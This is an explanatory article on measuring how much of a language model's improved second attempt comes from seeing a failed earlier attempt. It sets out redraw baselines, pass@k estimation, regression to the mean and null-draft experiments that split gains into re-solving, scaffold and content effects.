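# Second-attempt advantage: how much of a model's better answer comes from the failed attempt it was shown

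## Why a better second answer is hard to interpret

Second-attempt advantage is the improvement a language model makes over an earlier, failed attempt when it tries the task with that attempt in view. The phrase is only a description, and researchers study parts of the subject under other names, including second-pass gains, self-repair, contextual drag and handoffs. In each case, the improvement is hard to attribute because several things changed at once between the failed answer and the better one, and the better answer alone does not show which of them mattered.

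*Escalate on Failure* (Hudes, 2026), for example, describes a setup that ran on a single workstation. Its tasks are 225 programming exercises from Aider Polyglot, a public benchmark, and each exercise has tests that decide whether a program is right. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gets four fast tries, then two in a slower mode in which it reasons at length before it answers. If all six fail, a different model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, takes over in a new conversation. It receives the original task, a one-line list of the earlier attempts, the latest test output, and the program files as Qwen left them. On some exercises, DeepSeek then writes a program that passes.

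It is tempting to credit the material that changed hands. But such a success fits at least five accounts:

- DeepSeek could have solved the exercise alone, from the task text, without any of Qwen's work.
- One more try was enough. The seventh attempt might have passed whichever model made it, Qwen included.
- The form of the request helped. A prompt that asks for the repair of an existing program sets a different job from a prompt that asks for a new one, and it may draw out a more complete answer even when the existing program is worthless.
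- DeepSeek learned from the earlier attempts what to avoid. Six failures along one route are a reason to look for another.
- The material contained facts that DeepSeek used, such as an expected output in the test report or a sound helper function in the half-finished files.

More than one of these can hold for the same exercise. The last is also weaker evidence of collaboration than it looks, because the test report came from the test suite. DeepSeek could have gotten a similar report by writing one bad program of its own.

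A further complication is that DeepSeek always went last, so it attempted only the exercises that six earlier tries had failed to solve, which are the hardest in the set. Its success rate on these exercises should be compared with its success rate on the same exercises with nothing from Qwen in the prompt, rather than with its average score over all 225.

### The basic terms

The *sender* is the model or agent that made the earlier attempt. An agent is a model that works in a loop, where it issues a command or an edit, reads the result, and decides on the next step. The *receiver* is the model that sees the earlier attempt and tries next. The sender and receiver can be the same model, as when a model is given back a program it wrote that failed its tests.

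A *transcript* is the record of an attempt that is passed to the receiver. It can include the reasoning, actions, tool outputs and answer, or only some of these. Hudes's second model sees a transcript with little of this material. A transcript that contains only a proposed answer or program is a *draft*.

Two kinds of uninformed attempt serve as comparisons. In a *fresh start*, the receiver attempts the task without seeing any earlier attempt. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this clean-slate generation. A *redraw* is another independent attempt by the same model from the original prompt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) calls this blind resampling. If a model is retrying its own work, a fresh start and a redraw are the same thing. If the sender and the receiver differ, a redraw by the sender shows how the old model would have done by trying again, while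 a fresh start by the receiver shows how the new model would have done without the transcript.

An *error signal* is information that an attempt is wrong. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a bare verdict of failure, raw diagnostics such as a failed test with its expected output, and a written critique from another model or from the receiver itself. Even a bare verdict can help the receiver. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a receiver that knows nothing about the subject guesses right 25% of the time. If it learns that the sender chose B and that B is wrong, it guesses among the other three options and is right 33% of the time, even though the sender contributed no knowledge of the subject. Without the verdict, the receiver can't rule out B and may take it for good advice.

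### Why another try can succeed without any help

A language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A high temperature raises the chance of picking unlikely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one. When a model writes a program, one different pick early on can lead to a different algorithm.

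At temperature 0, a second try should in principle repeat the first. When Verma was preparing an experiment, retries came back identical byte for byte, which would have made a redraw pointless, so the retries in the experiment used a temperature of 0.8. But temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs. The way a server batches requests and the low-level routines that do its arithmetic can change the model's choice when two options are nearly tied, a problem that Gonuguntla (2026) examines for coding agents in *The Replay Gap*. Agents are especially sensitive to such changes because each command affects what the agent reads next. Researchers measuring an agent's performance therefore repeat the same run many times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses ten runs for each configuration, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs on a single task for each pairing.

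A single failure is thus one draw from a range of possible outcomes. Suppose that a model solves a certain task with probability p on each independent try. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2, a model that gets three tries has a 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 chance of solving the task at least once, or about half, without any feedback between tries. Something must still identify the correct answer. Programming exercises have tests for this, but many other tasks don't, so a high pass@k is less useful for them in practice.

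For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average of the values for the individual tasks, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula usually gives a higher number. For example, if a benchmark has one task with p = 0.4 and another that the model can never solve, the average p is 0.2, which would suggest 49% for three tries. The true figure is the average of 78% and 0%, or 39%. Using the average success rate would therefore overrate redraws and underrate the retry method compared with them.

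In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger batch of n attempts, of which c are correct. The standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, the estimate for k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula would again give 49%, and over many such batches that method underestimates pass@k on average.

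All of this assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. A try made after seeing the failed attempt breaks this condition because its prompt is different. Yen and colleagues define a separate measure for that case, Seq@K, which is the chance of solving a task within K tries when each later prompt includes the earlier attempts and some feedback on them. If a model solves more tasks in three informed tries than in one uninformed try, that doesn't show it used the feedback, because it also had two more tries. Testing for that requires comparing three informed tries with three uninformed ones.

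This is the simplest form of *budget matching*, which means giving every condition under comparison the same number of attempts, tokens or amount of money. A prompt that includes a long transcript costs more to process than the task alone, so conditions with the same number of attempts can differ in cost. Whether to count the cost of the sender's attempt depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding whether to build a two-stage system has to include it in that system's cost and let a one-stage alternative spend the same total. A user whose cheap model has already failed has spent that money either way, and only has to compare continuing from the transcript with starting over.

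### Where the situation arises

In the most familiar setting, a review pipeline, one model writes a draft and another (or the same one) is asked to find the errors and produce something better. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, two well-known methods from 2023, a model works from criticism of its own output. For programming problems, *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) uses a review prompt with instructions to identify errors or suboptimal logic and return a corrected version, which implies that the draft needs fixing.

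Retry loops work in much the same way, except that the review is automated. When a program fails its tests, the model gets the program back along with the test output. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) points out that people who build such loops tend to make three assumptions together: that seeing the failed code again is useful, that the test evidence adds to this benefit, and that an informed retry beats a new sample that uses the same amount of compute. Each assumption could be false while the others are true.

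Cascades, such as the one on Hudes's workstation, start with a cheap or fast model and escalate to a stronger one after a failure. The model shown the failed attempt is therefore usually the more capable one, so it is hard to rule out that it could have solved the task alone.

Several coding products let a user switch models while an agent is working. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the new model has to continue a long sequence of steps that another model took, and *Handoff Debt* (2026) looks at coding agents that take over interrupted tasks. In these cases the receiver inherits edited files as well as text, so deleting the conversation but keeping the files removes only part of the earlier attempt.

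This problem is easier to overlook in evaluations that reuse recorded transcripts, because they are not designed to study second attempts. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that have not yet learned to follow instructions and cannot reliably begin an agent's work by themselves. Each model continues from the opening steps of a run by another, instruction-trained model. The researchers checked that these steps did not give away the solution, but the steps may still show how a code repository is laid out or which files look relevant. Every model gets the same opening for a given task, which keeps the comparison fair, but each score still reflects both the model and the opening. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a shortcut in which the recording covers the whole conversation before the final reply, and only that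 reply is scored. The risk of misreading the score is greater here, because the other model may already have made the decisive concessions or mistakes.

### What a misreading costs

Suppose a sender fails 100 tasks and a receiver, with the transcripts in its prompt, solves 30 of them. A dashboard would show 30 rescued tasks, but their meaning depends on how many of the 100 the receiver solves from a fresh start, which the dashboard doesn't show.

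If the receiver also solves 30 tasks without the transcripts, the transcripts did not raise the total. A developer who credits the 30 to the combination of the two models will keep paying for the first stage on every task. If the first stage fails on most tasks, sending tasks straight to the receiver would be cheaper and solve nearly as many.

If the receiver solves 10 of the 100 tasks when it starts alone, the transcripts account for a gain of 20 tasks. A developer could then make the mistake of cutting the sender because it solved none of the tasks itself, even though its failed runs may have located the faulty file or reproduced the bug. It is also easy to overrate the receiver, since someone who ranks models by their second-attempt scores would expect it to solve 30 similar tasks alone instead of 10.

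If the number is 45, showing the transcripts leads to 15 fewer successes. The advantage of seeing the earlier attempt is then negative, but the dashboard still shows 30 rescues and no sign of a problem, and the receiver looks worse than it is. The likely mechanism is *anchoring*, the pull of a shown attempt on the next one. A receiver given a complete program tends to edit it, which works if the fault is a misplaced index but fails if the whole approach was wrong. Starting from scratch, it might have chosen a better approach. Cheng and colleagues call this pull contextual drag when it draws a model towards errors like those in the attempt it has just seen.

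Whether a draft helps or hurts is therefore an open question for each new combination of task, sender and receiver. Ning and colleagues compared models' drafts with empty drafts of the same form. They found that a weaker model's drafts made no clear difference to a stronger receiver's scores on multiple-choice questions but lowered them on programming problems, while a stronger model's drafts mostly helped a weaker receiver.

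## How a second-attempt gain divides into parts

In a retry loop or a cascade, the receiver gets only tasks that the sender has failed. This filter makes second attempts look like an improvement even when the receiver sees nothing of the first attempt.

### Selection on failure

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 easier tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of 100 harder ones. On average, its first try solves 80 + 10 = 90 tasks, or 45%, and fails on 20 easier tasks and 90 harder ones. If the model tries those 110 tasks again from the original prompt, with no information from the failed attempts, it solves an average of 16 easier tasks and 9 harder ones. Those 25 tasks are 22.7% of the failures, and they raise the total from 45% to 57.5%.

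This is regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result that was partly luck tend to score closer to the average the next time. A failed task has the lowest possible score, so a retry can only raise it. If the model redid all 200 tasks, it would still recover 25 of its failures, but it would also fail 25 of the 90 tasks it had solved, and the total would be 90 again. A system that keeps every pass and retries only the failures gets the gains without the losses. That is a good reason to build one if the tests are reliable, but the gain is not evidence that the retry prompt works.

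Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give an identity that covers both cases. If a model revises every answer, the net change in accuracy is

(1 − a) · r − a · d,

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that become right (the repair rate), and d is the share of right answers that become wrong (the damage rate). For the redraw of all 200 tasks, this comes to 0.55 × 0.227 − 0.45 × 0.278 = 0. If tests protect the right answers, d is zero and only the repairs count. A repair rate of 22.7% therefore means little until there is a redraw to compare it with.

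The size of the redraw gain depends on how unevenly the difficulty is spread. If m is the average chance of success and v is the variance of that chance across tasks, a redraw solves a share of the failures equal to

m − v / (1 − m).

In the example, m is 0.45 and v is 0.35² = 0.1225, which gives 22.7% again. A redraw would solve 45% of the failures if every task had the same 45% chance, but none if every task were either certain or impossible for the model. Both cases are compatible with a first-try score of 45%, so researchers can't work out the redraw's result from that score and have to run it. They rarely do, and Verma points out that the usual baseline for self-repair is a model that does not retry at all.

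The tasks left for later tries are harder. After two tries, 85 of the 200 tasks remain unsolved, and only 4 of those are easier ones. A third redraw would solve about 13% of the 85, so a retry method will look worse if it starts at the third try than if it starts at the second.

Selection also lowers a different receiver's score on the sender's failures, as long as the two models find roughly the same tasks hard. Suppose the receiver solves 90% of the easier half of the benchmark and 20% of the harder half. It scores 55% overall, but from a fresh start it solves only 36 of the sender's 110 failures, or 33%. If it solves 40% of those failures with the transcripts, the transcripts appear to have helped, because the correct baseline is 33%. Comparing the 40% with the overall score of 55% would wrongly suggest that they did harm.

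The same problem arises when people retake exams. McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, asked whether doctors who pass at a resit have gotten better or just luckier, since regression to the mean alone can raise the average mark of failed candidates. They modeled 70,856 attempts at the first part of a British qualification and found real improvement up to about the tenth attempt. For tests of cognitive ability, Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, pooled 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average practice effect of 0.26 standard deviations, which was larger when people had coaching or took an identical test. A later review, *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, puts the average at 0.37 to 0.42 for identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate versions.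 Unlike a person, who remembers the first sitting and can study before the next one, a model making a redraw has no memory of its first attempt. There is therefore no practice effect, and the model can learn from that attempt only through the prompt.

### Four success rates and the differences between them

To separate the parts of a gain, take a fixed set of tasks that the sender failed and measure four success rates on it:

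- S, the sender's rate on a redraw;
- F, the receiver's rate from a fresh start;
- N, the receiver's rate with the review prompt and a *null draft*, a placeholder that has the form of an attempt but none of its content;
- T, the receiver's rate with the same review prompt and the real transcript.

The sender's first attempts solved none of these tasks, so the whole gain is T, and it can be written as a sum of differences:

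T = S + (F − S) + (N − F) + (T − N).

S is the gain from another draw with nothing changed. F − S is the difference in ability between the two models on these tasks. Together they make up F, the *re-solving effect*, which is the part of the gain that the receiver would have achieved alone. N − F is the *scaffold effect*, which comes from the review prompt and the format of a draft. T − N is the *content effect*, which is the difference between showing the real attempt and showing an empty one.

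Here is an invented case with 200 failed tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Rate | Part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, first attempt | 0 | 0% | |
| Sender, redraw | 40 | 20% | 20 points from another draw |
| Receiver, fresh start | 70 | 35% | 15 points from ability |
| Receiver, null draft | 76 | 38% | 3 points from the scaffold |
| Receiver, real transcript | 90 | 45% | 7 points from content |

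A log of this system would record 90 rescued tasks. The receiver would have solved 70 on its own, and the sender's text accounts for a net 14.

If the sender and the receiver are the same model, S and F are the same and the ability part disappears. The part for another draw disappears when researchers measure the gain on all tasks, including those the sender solved, because a redraw of the full set scores the same as the first try on average. Ning and colleagues ran their comparison on whole benchmarks, so they need only three parts (re-solving, scaffold and content). An analysis that applies their accounting to failures alone must include the redraw part again, or the gain from redrawing will be counted as the receiver's superior ability.

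Yen and colleagues found that the gain from redraws did not predict the gain from feedback across 26 combinations of model and benchmark. Success within five independent tries and success within five tries with feedback had a correlation of 0.68, but mostly because both include the same kind of first try. When they looked only at what tries two to five added, the correlation was −0.08. A model that gains a lot from redraws may gain little from feedback, and vice versa, so the two gains need to be measured separately.

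The content effect is also a net figure. In the example, the receiver solved 65 tasks under both prompts, 25 only with the real transcript, and 11 only with the null draft, so the net gain of 14 is 25 tasks gained minus 11 lost. Gains and losses can be even closer in real data. For one pair of models, Ning and colleagues found that the receiver got 44 of 451 expert-level questions right only with the real draft and 36 only with the empty one.

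The 25 gains and 11 losses can reflect luck as well as the transcript's effect. Suppose that with the null draft the receiver is certain to solve 60 of the 200 tasks, has an even chance on each of 32, and has no chance on the other 108. It would solve 76 on average, as in the table, but two runs with the same null draft would each solve about 8 tasks that the other missed. Much of the apparent harm in the example could be noise of this kind. The net figure is more reliable because chance gains and losses cancel on average, although a single run still leaves some error in it. Finding which tasks a transcript helps or hurts takes repeated runs of both conditions.

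### Why the parts depend on the order of subtraction

The sum above adds the scaffold first and the content second. A researcher could reverse the order by giving the receiver the original task prompt with the transcript's findings attached as plain notes, without a draft to review. Suppose the receiver then solves 39%. The total gain is still 10 points, but content now accounts for 39 − 35 = 4 of them instead of 7, and the scaffold for 45 − 39 = 6 instead of 3.

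The two orders disagree because the notes and the review prompt interact. The review prompt alone adds 3 points and the notes alone add 4, but together they add 10. The extra 3 points may arise because the instruction to look for errors makes the receiver check the notes before relying on them. Whichever part comes last in the subtraction gets these points. One compromise, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over the possible orders and would give 5.5 points to the notes and 4.5 to the review prompt. This treats the parts evenly, but it is still a convention for dividing a gain that they produced together.

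A model's ability also interacts with the transcript's content. Suppose the sender sees its own transcript under the review prompt and solves 17% of the tasks, compared with 20% on a redraw. The prompt and transcript together lower the sender's solve rate by 3 points, while they raise the receiver's by 10. A transcript's value therefore depends on which model reads it. A ceiling can have a similar effect, since a receiver that solves 95% of the tasks from a fresh start can gain at most 5 points from anything in the prompt. Ning and colleagues' accounting allows for such interactions because it does not assume that the parts are independent. The interactions show up as parts that differ in size when the task, the models or their roles change.

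Which difference matters usually depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing between passing on the transcript and starting clean needs T − F, which is 10 points in the example. If an empty template is also an option, the relevant difference is T − N, or 7 points. A developer deciding whether to use a second model should begin with F − S.

Parts that add up exactly can still be misleading. Chen and colleagues, for example, divide the gain from revision by whether the grading software could find an answer in the model's text. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at first, and 10 of its wrong answers count as wrong only because the text broke off before the answer. On revision, 7 of those 10 become readable and right. Among the other 90 questions, 4 wrong answers become right and 3 right answers become wrong. Accuracy rises by 8 points, with 7 from readability and only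 a net 1 from better answers.

Chen and colleagues found that readability effects were larger than the effects of changed answers in the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common. For some combinations, changing the prompt altered where the text broke off and turned an apparent harm from revision into an apparent gain. A readable second answer can also come from an ordinary redraw or from a review prompt that spells out the required format. In the four-rate comparison, the first would count towards another draw and the second towards the scaffold.

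But Chen and colleagues warn that their identity is algebraic, not a causal estimate. It sorts questions by whether both answers were readable, which the revision itself partly determines. The four rates avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what goes into each prompt and runs every condition on the same tasks. T − N is therefore the causal effect of replacing an empty draft with the real one for this receiver under this prompt.

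### What a transcript can add

The content effect measures how much difference a transcript made, but not which parts of the transcript were responsible. What a transcript can contribute depends first on where its contents came from.

When a model reviews its own draft without tools or test results, it has the same task text and weights (the numbers it learned in training) that it used to write the draft. The draft also depended on random picks made in sampling, but these are unrelated to the right answer. Given the task and the weights, the *mutual information* between the draft and the right answer (the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is therefore zero.

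In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) base their account of revision on this idea. They define a revision's information gain as the mutual information between the new answer and the correct one, given the task and the previous answer. They argue that a model working only from its own earlier answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the correct one, so "reflection" amounts to generating another answer with the old one in view. If so, revision without outside information should do no better than a redraw, which experiments can test.

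To measure this, Tao and colleagues run each pass ten times and compare how often the answer is right. On multiple-choice questions, they estimate the gain as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new success rate to the old one. A rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 0.32 bits, and the reverse is an equal loss. The estimate is therefore accuracy on another scale, and Tao and colleagues write that it is "not an independent source of evidence" beyond accuracy and, for their task of rating film reviews, the squared error. It is useful for putting both tasks on one scale.

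The estimate also does not match the definition, since the estimate is often negative and mutual information never is. The experiments test whether accuracy rises. Zero mutual information does not determine whether it will, because a revision can raise or lower accuracy without adding outside information.

The evidence also has limits. The measure only works for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. The second-pass prompt asks the model to agree or disagree with an earlier answer, which may itself encourage changes, and a more neutral prompt reduced the damage on film ratings. The results mostly fit the prediction, with a small exception on a set of open-ended questions about the timing of events, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when it revised its answers (54.8%) than when it answered afresh (53.0%). Tao and colleagues write that no model made a significant gain this way, but their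 table marks this one as significant.

A more basic limit is that mutual information doesn't account for the work needed to reach an answer. The text of a math problem already determines its solution, so someone with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it. Models get such problems wrong because their computation is limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information for observers with limited computation and shows that computation can create such information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) illustrates the difference with encryption. Encrypting a text removes no classical information, but a reader who can't decrypt the text can't use the information in it. Decryption makes that information usable without adding any in the classical sense.

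A failed draft can help in the same way. Suppose a model has to factor 8,051 and tries one prime number after another, but reaches its length limit after testing 79. If the model is shown this work on a second attempt, it can start at the next prime, 83, and finish at once, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. The draft contained no outside evidence, only completed work. A fresh start with the same length limit might stop at the same place. Tao and colleagues' argument therefore establishes that a model's own unaided draft brings in no new evidence, but not that the draft is useless. The benefit also depends on whether the work is correct. If the model had tested 83 in the first attempt and made an arithmetic error, it would miss the answer in the second by relying on that result.

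A draft from another model can give the receiver outside evidence, because the two models may have learned from different data. For instance, the draft may use the new name of a renamed library function, which the receiver hasn't learned. But the same program can also contain a faulty algorithm, and nothing marks which part to trust. In Tao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made different errors on about 30% of the questions, yet seeing the other's answer helped only when the stronger model had written it, and only on the first revision.

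Tool outputs and test results are a different kind of evidence, because they record what happened when the sender ran a program or opened a file. They don't depend on either model's knowledge, though they can be out of date if the files have changed since. A receiver with the same tools could collect most of them again, so they mainly save it steps, but a receiver without tools has no other way to get them.

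Yen and colleagues show how much outside evidence can matter when the form of the help stays similar. They used specialist tasks in which graders check each answer against a rubric, a list of requirements, and measured the share of requirements missed by the first attempt that the best later attempt met. This share was 36.5% for independent tries, 34.4% for tries given only a notice of failure, and 36.8% for tries given a written critique from a model that had not seen the rubric. A critique without new evidence therefore helped about as much as another independent try. When the critic had seen the rubric, the share was 73.8%. However, the rubric is unusually direct evidence because it contains the requirements the graders apply, and a failed transcript will seldom include anything like it.

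### When a wrong answer is a clue

A verdict of failure is also outside evidence, and its value depends on how many answers are possible. With k equally likely options, ruling one out raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/k to 1/(k − 1). For four options, this is the rise from 25% to 33% described earlier. On a yes-or-no question, the chance rises from 50% to 100%, so the verdict reveals the answer. When the task is to write a program or give an open-ended numerical answer, ruling out one wrong answer leaves almost as many possible answers as before.

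The effect can be larger when the receiver has some knowledge of the subject. Suppose that on a four-option question, a model picks the correct answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time, and each of the other two 10% of the time. A redraw succeeds 30% of the time. If the most common wrong answer is ruled out and the model divides its choices among the other three in the same proportions as before, it succeeds 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. This doubles its chance of success without any information about why the rejected answer was wrong.

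This affects how to read another experiment by Tao and colleagues, in which they told models that their answers to four-option questions were wrong. They compared the share of answers each model corrected with 33.3%, the rate for blind guessing among the remaining options. DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) were above that rate, GPT-4o (33.4%) was level with it, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B (about 17%) were below it. But this baseline assumes that the model knows nothing about the question. A model with partial knowledge could score 41.3% just by excluding the rejected option, without diagnosing its error. A closer baseline would be the model's accuracy when its answer is redrawn from the original prompt until it differs from the rejected one.

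In the four-rate comparison, any benefit from ruling out an answer counts as content, because a null draft contains no real answer to rule out. If the 200 tasks in the example were multiple-choice questions and the receiver knew that the sender had failed them, some of the 7 points could come just from knowing that one option was wrong. To find out how many, a researcher could add a condition in which the receiver learns which answer was wrong but doesn't see the reasoning behind it.

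## Experiments that replace another model's draft with an empty one

Ning and colleagues compared real drafts with empty ones on 1,703 questions and programming problems to find out why a second model's review improves a first model's work. Most of the improvement had little to do with what the first model wrote. But the second model reviewed both correct and incorrect drafts without being told which were which, and the results for failed drafts have to be worked out from counts in the paper's appendix.

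### The four conditions

For each task, Ning and colleagues gave the sender and the receiver the same direct prompt, which produced the sender's draft and an answer from scratch by the receiver. They then gave the receiver a review prompt twice, once with an empty draft and once with the sender's draft.

The software saved the sender's answer, so the receiver reviewed the same answer that counted towards the sender's score. The receiver generated new answers in each condition, and no prompt included the name of the model that wrote the draft.

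For multiple-choice questions, a draft consists of two one-sentence reasons and a letter. In the review prompt, the receiver is told to find errors in the draft and then give its own best answer. The null draft has two filler reasons, one of which includes the disclaimer that it "does not address the current question", and a letter from A to D calculated by formula from the question text. For programming, the null draft is a valid Python stub that does nothing and has comments marking it as unrelated to the task. If the problem requires a function, the stub uses the right function name.

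In the main experiment, a weaker model wrote drafts and a stronger one reviewed them. GPT-5-mini reviewed drafts by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed drafts by GPT-4o-mini. Ning and colleagues then swapped the roles within each pair. They used the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, 451 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions), and 1,054 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which checks programs by running tests.

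### Multiple-choice questions: the stronger model answers again

On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3%, and the score rose to 87.4% after Gemini Flash reviewed its answers. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered from scratch and 90.4% when it was given an empty draft. The 54-point gain combines +56.6 points from re-solving, +0.5 from the scaffold, and −3.0 from the content of GPT-4o-mini's drafts. The last figure could easily be due to chance, since Gemini Flash got 4 questions right only with the real draft and 10 only with the empty one (p = 0.18).

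The baseline scores of the other pair were closer, at 61.6% for Gemini Flash Lite and 76.3% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored 74.7% with the null draft and 79.3% with the real one. The content effect of +4.5 points was also not significant (p = 0.095). On Humanity's Last Exam, the content effect was +1.8 points for GPT-5-mini and −2.4 for Gemini Flash, and neither was significant.

The drafts may still have had an effect. With only 198 questions, the GPQA results are compatible with an effect of anything from about 0 to +9 points for GPT-5-mini and from −7 to +1 for Gemini Flash. But they do rule out the content of the drafts as the source of most of Gemini Flash's 54-point gain.

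Ning and colleagues read individual cases and found that the receiver tended to work through the question again and replace the answer rather than correct it. This can fix wrong answers but also introduce errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini Flash Lite got 57 questions right. GPT-5-mini got only 20 of those right after reviewing Flash Lite's answers, compared with 15 from a fresh start, so even a correct draft had limited influence.

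### Programming problems: an empty stub beats a weak draft

The results for code look very different. Each row of the table shows how many of the 1,054 problems the models solved.

| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver, fresh start | Receiver, null draft | Receiver, real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 533 (50.6%) | 644 (61.1%) | 917 (87.0%) | 884 (83.9%) |
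| GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 300 (28.5%) | 454 (43.1%) | 906 (86.0%) | 823 (78.1%) |
| GPT-5-mini → Gemini Flash Lite | 627 (59.5%) | 550 (52.2%) | 647 (61.4%) | 681 (64.6%) |
| Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 461 (43.7%) | 297 (28.2%) | 279 (26.5%) | 544 (51.6%) |

In the second row, re-solving adds 154 problems, the scaffold adds 452 and content takes away 83, for a total rise of 523.

For the two stronger receivers, the scaffold effect is by far the largest part, at +25.9 points for GPT-5-mini and +42.9 for Gemini Flash. Compared with a stub that does nothing, the weaker models' programs lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 3.1 points (p = 0.003) and Gemini Flash's by 7.9 (p < 0.001), both statistically significant drops. GPT-5-mini's score fell by 0.6 points on easy problems, 3.4 on medium ones and 5.1 on hard ones.

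Ning and colleagues describe one case in which the sender's program read its input in a fragile way and the receiver kept that part instead of rewriting it, an example of anchoring. In another case, the receiver completed the stub program by adding the missing input and output handling along with the solution.

### A strong draft in front of a weak receiver

With the roles swapped, the drafts helped. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.8% on GPQA with a null draft and 57.6% when shown Gemini Flash's answers, a content effect of +26.8 points. On code, the effect was +25.1 points. For Gemini Flash Lite shown GPT-5-mini's drafts, the effects were +14.6 points on GPQA and +3.2 on code. Five of the six content effects in the swapped roles were significant, all except the +2.9 points for Gemini Flash Lite on Humanity's Last Exam.

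Most of these GPQA drafts were correct, though, so a receiver could gain a lot by copying the letter. GPT-4o-mini did this imperfectly, finishing with 114 right answers when Gemini Flash's drafts had 178. The drafts were very useful to GPT-4o-mini, but a user would have been better off keeping Gemini Flash's answers.

Tao and colleagues found the same dependence on relative strength when they had five models revise one another's answers. Revision tended to help when the first answer came from a weaker source and to do harm when it came from an equal or stronger one. Human crowd workers were an exception, because their revisions made answers better on balance, or at least no worse, in nearly all combinations, even when the first answer came from a model that outperformed them. But the experiment had no null drafts, so there is no way to tell how much of the workers' improvement came from seeing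 the first answer and how much they would have come up with alone.

### What happened when the sender was wrong

The averages above mix failed drafts with correct ones. For the two main pairs, Ning and colleagues also count the tasks with each of the 16 possible patterns of right and wrong across the four conditions. The results below add up the eight patterns in which the sender was wrong.

| Benchmark and receiver | Sender's failures | Fresh start | Null draft | Failed draft | Content effect |
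|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-5-mini | 76 | 45 (59.2%) | 45 (59.2%) | 51 (67.1%) | +7.9 |
| GPQA, Gemini Flash | 132 | 114 (86.4%) | 116 (87.9%) | 110 (83.3%) | −4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini | 394 | 64 (16.2%) | 72 (18.3%) | 71 (18.0%) | −0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini Flash | 400 | 166 (41.5%) | 156 (39.0%) | 140 (35.0%) | −4.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini | 521 | 325 (62.4%) | 403 (77.4%) | 368 (70.6%) | −6.7 |
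| LiveCodeBench, Gemini Flash | 754 | 258 (34.2%) | 608 (80.6%) | 527 (69.9%) | −10.7 |

Failed programs lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 6.7 points, compared with 3.1 for all programs, and Gemini Flash's by 10.7, compared with 7.9. Correct programs made almost no difference. When Gemini Flash Lite's program was correct, GPT-5-mini solved 516 of 533 problems with the real draft and 514 with the stub.

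On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's small overall benefit from seeing the real draft instead of an empty one came entirely from drafts that were already right. It gained 9 of the 57 questions with correct drafts and lost 1 of the other 394. Of the 400 questions GPT-4o-mini got wrong, Gemini Flash solved 140 when it reviewed the failed drafts and 166 when it started fresh. The only apparent benefit from failed drafts was GPT-5-mini's 7.9-point improvement on GPQA, where it gained 11 questions and lost 5, a difference that chance could explain.

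In these data, a failed draft from a weaker model never clearly helped, and on code it clearly hurt. Ning and colleagues didn't sample new answers from the weaker model, so we don't know how many of the problems it failed it would have solved on another try.

### Why the scaffold effect on code is hard to interpret

The scaffold effect is the study's most surprising result and its least secure. The fresh start uses a direct prompt and no draft, while the null-draft condition uses a review prompt and a stub, so the gain could come from the instruction to look for errors, the stub, or both together. Ning and colleagues tried a more generic stub without the required function name, and the scores hardly changed (86.4% instead of 87.0% for GPT-5-mini, and 85.1% instead of 86.0% for Gemini Flash). The name therefore isn't responsible, but the review instructions and the rest of the stub still could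 be. They did not test the review instructions without a stub or the direct prompt with one.

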